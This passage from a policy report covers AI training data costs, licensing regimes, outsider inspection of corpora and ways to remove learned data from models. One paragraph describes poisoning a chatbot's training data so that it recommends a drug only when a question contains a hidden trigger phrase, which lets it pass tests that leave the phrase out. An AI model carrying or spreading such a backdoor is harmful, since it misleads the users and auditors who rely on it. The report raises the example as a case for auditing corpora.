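A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, the larger Comma run took about 8 × 10²² operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴ for Apertus 70B, about 80 times as many. They used about 6 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), which would cost $12 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A billion-dollar training run would cost about 80 times as much.

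No experiment has measured how much data restrictions reduce model performance at that scale. The loss could be larger because a bigger model needs more text and would exhaust an open corpus sooner, or smaller because a capable model may learn a missing subject from fewer examples.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) gives evidence for the second effect. In one experiment, two 7-billion-parameter models read sentences that gave countries' capitals but were not trained to predict the capital. The researchers then restored this part of the training at different stages. By the last stage, the two models needed 1.8 and 1.1 percent of the tokens that a new model would need to learn the capitals.

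Researchers trained another model after removing 97 percent of the documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, against 76 percent for an unfiltered model. After the researchers restored the documents, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Its ability to write working code took longer to recover. On a set of programming tasks, 18 percent of its answers compiled at first, against 41 percent for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13 percent of its original run, 37 percent compiled.

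These results could weaken a specialist publisher's position. A developer could train a general model on free text, find out where it is weak, and license a small amount of medical or legal material near the end of training. The developer would still have to license some material, but not the whole archive.

### What would it cost to pay everyone?

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write a training corpus from scratch. They assume that writers produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The formula is

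cost = (number of words ÷ 1,800 words an hour) × $3.85

or about $2.14 per thousand words. A novel of 70,000 words would cost $150. A corpus of 15 trillion English tokens, at about three quarters of a word per token, would cost $24 billion.

Applied to 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, this method puts the cost of the data at no less than ten times the cost of training for every model, and at 300 times for GPT-4. Paying for one corpus would take more than a tenth of a year's revenue for eight of the ten companies examined, and more than a full year's revenue for three of them.

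The wages and writing speed are deliberately low. This method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while the fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. The estimate may still be far more than developers would pay, because the text already exists and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that many archives add very little on their own.

Prices also vary with the kind of work. Microsoft paid HarperCollins $5,000 a title, and the *Bartz* settlement, which resolved piracy claims, came to about $3,000 a book. One million books would cost $150 million by Kandpal and Raffel's method, $3 billion at the settlement figure and $5 billion at the HarperCollins price. A 100-word forum post would cost 21 cents by Kandpal and Raffel's method, which is probably more than any developer would offer.

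### A laboratory, a start-up and a university

Suppose a laboratory, a start-up and a university each want to train a model on the same 10 million works. The laboratory spends $1 billion on computing, the start-up $20 million and the university $5 million. The laboratory then earns $20 billion a year from its model and the start-up $10 million, while the university gives its model away. The works' owners could charge $5 a work or 1 percent of revenue, or they could put the works in a free commons.

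| | Laboratory | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1 billion | $20 million | $5 million |
| Fixed price: due before training | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Fixed price as a share of computing | 5% | 250% | 1,000% |
| Revenue share: due before training | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Revenue share: due each year afterwards | $200 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| Free commons: licence fees | $0 | $0 | $0 |

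The start-up would have to pay the fixed price before earning any revenue, so it would need to raise two and a half times its computing budget for data alone. The university could not take part. The laboratory would prefer the fixed price, because over five years it would pay $50 million instead of $1 billion.

Owners might also earn more from the revenue share. If only the laboratory could afford the fixed price, owners would receive $50 million once, compared with $200.1 million a year from 1 percent of revenue. But they would wait longer for their money, and would receive nothing if the models earned no revenue. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties as a way to include smaller developers, but note that the total might be less than the largest companies could pay in advance. A revenue share ignores losses, so the start-up would owe $100,000 even if it spent three times what it earned.

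Under a property regime, owners can agree to royalties instead of fixed prices, but the developer must still find them and sign contracts. If the 10 million works belonged to 100,000 owners, and each contract took two hours of staff time at $50 an hour, the contracts alone would cost $10 million. That is 1 percent of the laboratory's computing budget, half of the start-up's and twice the university's.

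A collecting society replaces those contracts with a single one and can charge either a fixed fee or a share of revenue. A data trust can charge in either way too, and its trustee could also exempt universities if the trust's terms allowed it. A levy on sales requires no payment before training. The commons is cheapest for all three developers, but it would probably contain fewer of the 10 million works, because owners who wanted payment would keep theirs out.

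### Does property protect the companies already at the top?

Critics argue that property rights in training data entrench incumbents, which can afford licences and have already trained on data they did not pay for. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge this objection to their proposal. The usual reply is that a newcomer without a billion dollars for computing could not compete anyway.

Whether that reply works depends on what the newcomer wants to build. In the example, data costs more than computing for the laboratory if the price exceeds $100 a work, for the start-up if it exceeds $2, and for the university if it exceeds 50 cents. A new company building a frontier model needs the billion dollars for computing anyway, and $50 million for data adds 5 percent. For a company training a small medical model, or a university studying how models learn, data could easily be the larger barrier.

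High prices would affect who could afford to train even at the frontier. At the HarperCollins price, 1 million books would cost five times as much as the laboratory's computing. Exclusive licences would be worse for newcomers than high prices because they would prevent newcomers from buying the data at all.

The advantage of having already trained a model is harder to remove. If a new property right covered only future training, incumbents could keep selling their existing models, and use them to generate training text for the next ones, while newcomers paid for the same data. A levy on sales would avoid much of this problem because it would apply to old and new models alike, as India's compulsory licence would.

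Owners can also use their property rights to help a newcomer. Dutch publishers gave their archives to GPT-NL, a public project with a tiny budget, and they could refuse the same archives to a large American company. But this helps only the developers that owners favour, and most start-ups are not government-backed national projects.

The incumbency argument is therefore strong against fixed prices and many separate contracts, but weaker against revenue shares. It is based mostly on cost estimates, because no country has yet introduced a general property right in training data for researchers to study.

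### Ways round a national regime

A developer that dislikes one country's rules can train in another country, build on a foreign model, or replace human text with machine-generated text. The table assumes courts treat unlicensed training as infringement, because otherwise developers would have little to avoid.

| Way round | Property, or a collective licence based on copyright | Data trust | Levy on sales | Commons with conditions |
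|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train abroad | Weak unless the law also covers sales | Weak for copyright, stronger for EU personal data | Holds | Weak |
| Build on foreign open weights | Holds only if the weights contain a copy | Weak without control over sales | Holds for sales, may miss internal use | Weak |
| Train on machine-written text | Weak unless it repeats protected wording | Weak without control over sales | Holds | Weak |
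| Learn from another model's answers | Weak for the original authors | Weak without control over sales | Holds | Weak |

**Training abroad.** A developer can do its copying in a country with looser copyright rules, which is why Getty dropped its training claim in London. Open Future's levy avoids this problem by applying to sales in the EU. Lawmakers could attach other conditions to sales. For example, a recital in the EU's AI Act says that developers selling in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever they train, but recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves.

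Another advantage of a trust that represents people's GDPR rights is that the GDPR can apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The patient in the hospital article therefore doesn't necessarily lose her protection when a developer trains in Texas, but her trustee would still need the legal power to act for her.

A local company may not have to train a large model. It can download the open weights of one that a foreign developer has released, add a small amount of lawful data and sell the result. The Norwegian experiment shows that this can work well, because publishers' books and newspapers were much less useful when training started from Mistral 7B than when it started from scratch. A newspaper could sue the local company if the weights contained a copy of its article, but whether weights contain such copies is still in dispute.

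A levy would apply to the local company's sales, but might miss a bank that runs the free model on its own computers without selling access to it. Blocking downloads would hurt the universities and start-ups that most need free models.

**Machine-written text.** A developer with a limited human corpus can use a model to rewrite it into more training text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that this approach cost about five times as much as repeating the original text for a model of 400 million parameters, but 2.6 times as much at 1.1 billion. The ratio fell because a small model did the rewriting, which made up a smaller share of the total cost as the model being trained grew.

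This method still needs some human text to start from. But once a model has rewritten the hospital article in new words, the newspaper has a weak copyright claim over the new version, because copyright does not protect facts. Machine-written text also makes it harder for a collecting society to tell whose work a developer used. The size of a revenue levy doesn't depend on whose work the developer used, though the society must still decide how to divide the money.

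In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers generated by a stronger one. The developer can give its model some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining the books and articles the stronger one was trained on. The stronger model's owner may forbid this in its terms of use, but a reporter whose article helped to train the stronger model is not a party to those terms.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil model, shows how hard these restrictions are to follow. Its developers let leading commercial models plan the work, write code and invent users' questions, but used open-weight models to write the answers that Agaram learned from. An audit of one version still found text from commercial models in two places, including 37 lines rewritten with Claude, which the developers kept out of the released model's data.

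Agaram's developers found that a Tamil dataset licensed for commercial use was derived from an English dataset whose licence banned it. They still released Agaram for commercial use because they believed a model is not an adaptation of its training data, but they said the law had not settled this. If courts agree with them, share-alike terms in a data commons would not extend to models trained on its data.

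Apertus also relied on a model trained elsewhere. The Swiss team removed opted-out sites from its training data, then used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, to score answers on controversial subjects during post-training. Those scores helped shape how Apertus responds, but Qwen's developer has not published that model's training data.

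## Who could inspect what a model was trained on?

Anyone can ask Qwen3-32B to score answers on a controversial subject, as the Swiss team did, but nobody outside Alibaba, its developer, can inspect the training data that led it to prefer some answers to others. Testing a model shows how it behaves in the situations the tester thinks of. Its training data can help explain why it behaves that way, and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

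### What only the data can show

Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of the 1,000 questions in a medical exam, and an auditor then finds 400 of the exam's questions, with their answers, in its training data. The model got 392 of those 400 right (98 percent), but only 508 of the other 600 (85 percent). The lower figure is probably a better guide to how the model would handle a new case, although the leaked questions may also have been easier. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

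Poisoned data is also hard to detect without access to the training corpus. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a particular drug could publish pages that teach it to do so only when a question contains an unusual phrase. The model would pass every test that leaves out the phrase. An auditor with the corpus could look for unusual phrases that repeatedly appear near the drug's name, but the search would be difficult because the poisoned pages may be a tiny share of the corpus.

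Some training material is a problem regardless of what the model produces. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, for example, and an image generator may have been trained on them even if it has never produced one.

Training data can also help explain a fault testers have already found. If a model gives dangerous advice about a medicine, it may have picked up the advice from a web forum or from a contractor's sample answer, and each would need a different fix. A forum post with the same advice suggests a source, but to prove that the post caused the answer, the developer would have to train a model without it and compare the two models.

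Nobody can read the whole training corpus of a frontier model. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. A right to inspect is therefore of little use without search tools, time on the developer's computers, and someone who can explain how the files are organised.

### How publishers inspected OpenAI's data

Discovery, the process in a US lawsuit by which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, has given outsiders some of their closest access to a frontier developer's training data, though under tight restrictions. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that inspectors in a California case against OpenAI had to use an offline computer in a secure room. In another discovery dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset but let it keep details such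 as the dataset's size under seal, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

The most detailed public account comes from the New York case. The New York Times and four other groups of publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), gave it in a motion asking the judge to penalise OpenAI. The motion presents only their side, and much of the evidence is redacted.

The Times asked OpenAI in February 2024 for a list of every item in its training datasets. OpenAI offered an inspection instead. That September it told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops OpenAI provided.

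The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers then spent three more months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run itself.

The publishers now allege that most of this work was unnecessary. They say an OpenAI witness testified in April 2026 that the company had already built and used tools to search for their articles, in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that fitted the publishers' request. If the publishers are right, a developer can defeat an inspection by misdescribing its own systems, because the inspectors rely on the developer to tell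 them what is possible.

By July 2026 the dispute over evidence had taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. The local newspaper could not afford litigation on that scale to find out what happened to its hospital article. The patient has no copyright in the article, so she could not bring such a case at all.

### Twenty million chats

The publishers also wanted to see how ChatGPT uses their work in its answers. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million, dated from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary, deleted and enterprise chats.

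OpenAI (2025) objected to handing over the whole sample. It argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the chats (200 to 1,200) might support their claim of word-for-word copying. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. The law firm Jones Walker explains that she considered even chats with no copied text relevant to fair use, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers replace the original articles. The National Law Review reports that the court upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

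In October, OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one instance in 830,000 chats, and the company says that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. But OpenAI holds tens of billions of chats, and at the same rate every ten billion would contain about 12,000 instances, so both sides can use the figure to support their case.

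The publishers dispute the sample itself. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after being sued, replaced a tenth of the chats the publishers had selected with others, and blacked out so much text that Wang called the first version "unusable". They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. It isn't clear which side any bias would favor, although someone who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely than most to delete the chat.

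Even a perfect sample of chat logs would reveal little about the training corpus. ChatGPT can copy an article it has fetched from the web, and it can learn from an article without ever repeating it. OpenAI also added a filter to block answers that reproduce protected text, which reduces the number of copies in the logs without changing what the model has learned. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs from before the filter was added, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

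Discovery also affected people outside the case. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty in October. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that only the Times's lawyers and expert analysts may see the chats, so the public learned little from them, and an outside computer scientist could not get them to check the count of 24.

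### What the law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach and requires developers to give the public a limited amount of information. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to publish a summary of its training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers must name the main public datasets they used and say whether they trained on licensed material, users' data and machine-written text. They must also describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

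Developers that crawl the web themselves must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of text they took from each. The local newspaper might find its website on the list, but would not learn whether the developer had used the hospital article. If the developer got the article from Common Crawl, the summary might name only Common Crawl. The template's size categories are also broad, with the middle one for text running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

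The Commission can ask for much more than the public sees. Developers must keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office will not check training data work by work for copyright compliance, so a rightholder who suspects that a particular work was copied still has to prove it in court.

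California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the rough number of data points, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. It doesn't have to name individual works, and the law sets no penalty of its own.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law would violate the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The dispute shows why such summaries tend to be vague. A developer can protect its secrets by describing its sources in terms that would fit any other developer, but readers then learn nothing about its model.

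### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. In the 2025 edition, 12 of these concern how the company acquired its data, including its five largest sources of each type. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14. A middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36.

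Part of the fall occurred because the researchers made the test harder by changing the questions and raising the standard for some of them. But companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

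A high score shows that a company has described its data, but the Index team does not open the files to see whether the description is true.

### Can outsiders work it out from the model?

If a model without web search receives the first two sentences of the hospital article and reproduces the next ten sentences exactly, its training data almost certainly included a copy of the article. The test does not show whether the developer got that copy from the newspaper, from one of the forty sites that reprinted it, or from a user who pasted it into a chat.

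A failed test is much weaker evidence. Models memorise only part of their training data, so the newspaper cannot conclude that the developer left the article out.

Membership tests try to detect whether a model was trained on an article even if it hasn't memorised it. A model usually predicts text slightly better if it was trained on it, so a tester can measure how well the model predicts each word of the article. But models also predict clichés and standard phrases well, whether or not they were trained on that particular text, so the tester needs to know what score an article outside the training data would get.

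Suppose a test for whether a model was trained on an article wrongly flags 5 percent of unseen articles. A publisher with 10,000 articles would get about 500 hits from a model trained on none of them. A publisher that knew the error rate would realise that 500 hits don't show the model was trained on its articles. To measure that rate, though, it needs similar articles that it is sure the model never saw. It could use articles published after the model was trained, but these mention new people and events, which makes them harder to predict than older articles the model also never saw. On large language models trained on most documents only once or a few times, these tests have often done little better than guessing.

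A publisher can get stronger evidence by preparing for the test. It generates a million random numbers, publishes one of them on its pages and keeps the others secret. Later it checks the probability the model assigns to each number. If the developer never used the pages, the published number has a one in a million chance of ranking as the most likely. This method resembles the hidden markers that Chan and colleagues proposed for a data trust, and has similar weaknesses. Data cleaning may remove the number, it may appear too rarely for the model to learn it, and many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities that the publisher needs.

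With these methods, outsiders can sometimes prove that a model learned from a particular text, but they cannot list the rest of the corpus or show that something is absent from it.

### What researchers found in open corpora

If anyone can download a corpus, researchers can inspect it without a court order or the developer's help. In the best-known example, researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion links to images. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the dataset.

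David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the list in 2023. LAION had published a score for each image estimating how likely it was to be unsafe, which let him narrow the search. He then used digital fingerprints to compare the images with databases of known abuse material, so nobody on the project had to view them. The report, published that December, identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

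LAION's own safety filters had missed these images. A company with a private collection of web images could have the same problem, and outsiders would have no way to find it.

Open training data lets people investigate single answers. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, which searches more than 4 trillion tokens of that data for passages that match a model's answer word for word, and within seconds shows the documents that contain them. If OLMo recommended a dangerous dose, a doctor could check whether the same wording appeared on a particular forum. The tool misses paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

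Developers who release a model's weights rarely let outsiders inspect what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

### Who could look under each regime?

| Regime | Who could look | For what purpose | Could they publish their findings? |
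|---|---|---|---|
| Property | An owner who sues, or whose licence includes a right to audit | To check how the developer used the owner's works | Rarely, because contracts and court orders usually require secrecy |
| Data trust | The trustee and its experts | To check that the developer follows the trust's terms | To members, and to others if the terms allow it |
| Collective licensing | The collecting society or a public body | To divide the fee | Probably only totals |
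| Levy on sales | Nobody needs to; the collector checks sales figures | To calculate the payment | Sales totals only |
| Commons | Anyone, or anyone who accepts the terms | Whatever the terms allow, often anything | Usually |

The purpose of an inspection matters as much as the access. A newspaper that searches a corpus for its own articles has no reason to look for leaked exam questions or poisoned pages. If its expert found some by chance, a confidentiality order could prevent the expert from warning the public without the court's permission. A collecting society might need to know only that 4 percent of the corpus was music. For this reason, India's plan would have developers file a form about their data, but the form would be little use to a safety researcher.

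The founders of a data trust could give it a broader purpose by telling the trustee to look for dangerous material as well as breaches of the terms, and to publish what it found. The trustee would know what was in the trust's own data, but would need the developer's training records to find out what else went into the model. None of the pilots reached this stage.

A commons gives researchers the most freedom, but only with the shared corpus. A developer can train on the Common Pile and then add private archives, users' chats and contractors' examples. The public could then inspect only part of the model's training data, perhaps not the part that most shaped its behaviour. OLMo is easier to study because its developer also publishes the post-training data.

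### Does liability make developers hide their data?

Publishing a corpus gives rightholders evidence against the developer, as happened with the Pile and GEITje. If a US developer listed a million registered books it had copied without permission and then lost in court, it would owe at least $750 million. On this argument, stronger property rights would make models harder to inspect.

Lawsuits also force companies to disclose some information. The *Bartz* settlement produced a list of works that Anthropic probably wouldn't have published otherwise. But it took the threat of very large damages to get that list, and authors whose books weren't on it learned less.

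Copyright can't be the only reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues found that companies are about as secretive about the computing power they use in training, which no author can sue them over. Average scores were also low, at 37, in 2023, when most of today's copyright cases had not yet begun. Developers also want to hide their methods from competitors, including how they mix their data. If the appeals courts ruled that all training is fair use, developers would have less to fear from publishing their sources but might still prefer to keep them secret.

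Supporters of licensing reply that a developer cannot pay for data without recording what it bought. A contract with 50 newspapers has to name them, and a developer that pays per work has to count the works. The Index offers some indirect support. Stanford CRFM reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other inputs. Perhaps their customers ask about legal risks before they buy, though the Index does not test this explanation.

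The records that licensing creates would mostly be private, as today's contracts are. Licensed text is also harder to share with researchers, because a publisher that charges for its archive won't want the developer to post it online. For example, the newspaper archives added to GPT-NL's public corpus are less open to inspection than the corpus itself.

Licensing therefore helps auditors who can demand records, such as the EU's AI Office, more than those who have to rely on what developers publish. If lawmakers wanted publication as well, they could make it a condition of legal protection. For instance, a levy scheme could protect developers from claims over a source only if they had publicly disclosed it. Developers would then have a reason to be thorough, since they could still be sued over anything they left out.

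### Will the new US auditors see training data?

The US companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The deadline implements a two-page accord they signed with President Trump in September.

Under the accord, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including hacking, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks these controls, and the external auditor then assesses whether they work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the terms but doesn't mention training data, copyright or publication of the auditors' findings.

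An auditor could have good reason to ask for the training data. Suppose a company says that it filters instructions for making dangerous viruses out of its corpus. The auditor could read the company's policy or test whether the finished model gives such instructions, but only searching the corpus for documents that the filter missed would check the filter itself. A company in a copyright case may not want more experts making notes on its corpus, though, because the other side could demand those notes in discovery.

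The companies' commitments are voluntary, so no outsider can enforce them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The minimum standards for the controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should measure.

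Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Its writer, an auditor, would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable, since a company that picks and pays its own auditor can choose one that asks for less. Unless the government adds such rules, each company's contract will determine whether its auditor can search the training data, only read a description of it, or see neither.

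## Who could correct a model after training?

Only someone who controls a model's weights can change what it learned, and for most commercial chatbots that is the developer alone. An auditor who finds a patient's records in a corpus can report them but, like anyone else who wants a correction, has to persuade or compel the developer to make it. What they can reasonably demand depends on what each method of correction achieves.

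### From a filter to withdrawal

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Answers that the filter recognises | Everything in the weights | A little computing for each answer |
| Fine-tuning | The habit of giving certain answers | Most of what the model learned | Hours or days of computing |
| Unlearning | Much of the model's ability to use the targeted data | Traces that later training may revive | Similar to fine-tuning, plus testing |
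| Retraining without the data | All influence of the deleted files | Whatever the model can infer from other files | The whole training bill again |
| Withdrawal | Access to the model | Copies that other people have downloaded | Lost revenue until a replacement is ready |

Suppose a chatbot has learned from the hospital article that the patient has a hereditary illness. A filter is separate software that checks each answer and blocks any that connects her name with the illness. It can be ready in days, but the developer has to store her name and diagnosis for the filter to recognise them. Fine-tuning instead trains the model on examples in which it declines to discuss her. The model may still contain the diagnosis and reveal it when someone words the question differently.

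Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. Ordinary training makes the correct next token more likely, and the simplest unlearning method does the reverse on the sentences in the article. The developer trains on other text at the same time, because otherwise the model would get worse at everything.

Retraining from scratch without the article is the only one of these methods that guarantees the article had no influence. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers call it the "gold standard", but that it is often too expensive to use. Repeating the main training run of Apertus 70B would cost about $12 million. A laboratory whose model costs $1 billion to train could collect requests and retrain only four times a year, but that would still cost $4 billion. California's privacy law normally gives a business 45 days to answer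 a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

Withdrawing the model takes no computing, but a laboratory that earns $20 billion a year from it would lose about $55 million in revenue a day. The laboratory could recover some of that by offering an older version.

### How often does removed knowledge return?

Researchers often test whether unlearning can be undone by training the model a little further, then asking it about the material it was supposed to lose. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) describes one such test, in which guessing would score about 35 percent. Most unlearning methods brought the score below 40 percent. After one pass of training on similar but different examples, most models scored above 45 percent, and after five passes they scored about 50 percent. The researchers concluded that these methods mask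 knowledge instead of erasing it.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics also weakened the unlearning, though less than training on related material did. Developers often update their models, so they could reverse a correction by accident.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists three recovery methods that need no training: drawing varied answers instead of always taking the most likely words, repeating key words from the removed material, and quantization. Quantization rounds the weights so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Unlearning may change the weights so little that the original and corrected models become identical after rounding.

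Newer methods have done much better in their inventors' own tests. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model correctly answered only 3 percent of questions about the removed facts after further fine-tuning. The researchers then tried harder to revive the knowledge with more training, and tested the model on three topics left out of that training. It answered 5 percent correctly after 200 steps and 15 percent after 1,000. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a rise from 29.3 to 30.6 percent in a model that handles images and text, after training on a fifth of the removed data.

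Others had less success. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored highest of eight in one comparison, but its performance still suffered when the researchers trained the model on the removed text. This test is harsh because a model that had never seen the text could learn it the same way. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, with a model retrained without the data, and finds that its method resists relearning better than older ones but less well than retraining does. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reduces recovery but does not eliminate it.

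The results therefore range from almost no recovery of the removed information to substantial recovery. In the encouraging results, the method's inventors chose the attacks. Most of these experiments also remove a clearly defined list of facts, whereas the patient's illness might appear in forty reprints of the article and several forum threads, and the developer would have to find them all before targeting them.

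### What deletion means in law and in a model

Deletion laws are mostly written for something like a database, where a company can delete one record without changing the others. A model has no separate record to delete. Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, argue that people use "unlearning" for two different aims: removing data's influence on the weights and suppressing certain outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

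A filter suppresses the patient's diagnosis but leaves it in the model, so it would not satisfy a law that requires removal. Retraining without the article removes it but may not keep her illness secret. A user could type in her age, address and symptoms, and the model could infer the illness from what it learned about similar patients. In a real example from Bogen and colleagues, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures but can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were people's own photographs of him.

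Deciding what to remove is also hard. A woman who asks a developer to delete her photographs may or may not mean to include the family portrait, or a stranger's holiday picture with her in the background. No program can reliably determine whether an output is similar enough to a protected work to infringe copyright, since judges decide that case by case. Removing too much may also make the model worse at answering questions that seem unrelated to the removed material.

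The right correction therefore depends on the complaint. If the patient objects because nobody asked for her consent, removing her data addresses her objection even if the model can still guess her illness. If she fears her employer will find out, a good filter may protect her better than retraining. EU law has accepted suppression before. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Google had to hide certain links from people searching in the EU, but did not have to remove them from search results worldwide.

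Bogen and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. Developers would welcome that standard. In a consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, they mostly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical and that output filters should be used instead, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Civil society groups replied that a developer who cannot uphold people's rights is acting unlawfully. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* argues that innovation does not excuse building technology that cannot respect those rights.

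The disagreement is mainly about who should bear the consequences of a design choice. Developers are right that retraining a model for one person is out of proportion to the benefit, but they chose to train on personal data without a way to remove it. The ICO has not resolved this. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had changed their data protection practices or promised to. It also acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance and said it was raising them with the government (Privacy Laws & Business, *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*). *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) lists removing a person's details from a trained model among the problems the regulator accepts are still open.

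### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models built on data they should not have had, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the 2019 case of Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data. The FTC required the deletion of "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, ninety days to destroy the models it had developed with users' data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants have since sought the remedy in cases that do not involve unlawfully collected data.

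The FTC now seems less willing to use this power. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that in March Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as among "the more extreme measures". The agency has also cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. That order did not require Rytr to delete a model, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* takes the reversal as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

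European regulators have a broader power on paper. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set it out in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). If a developer trained on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The order has to be proportionate, so the authority can consider the risk to people, the amount of data, whether a correction is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would be enough. Authorities can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it.

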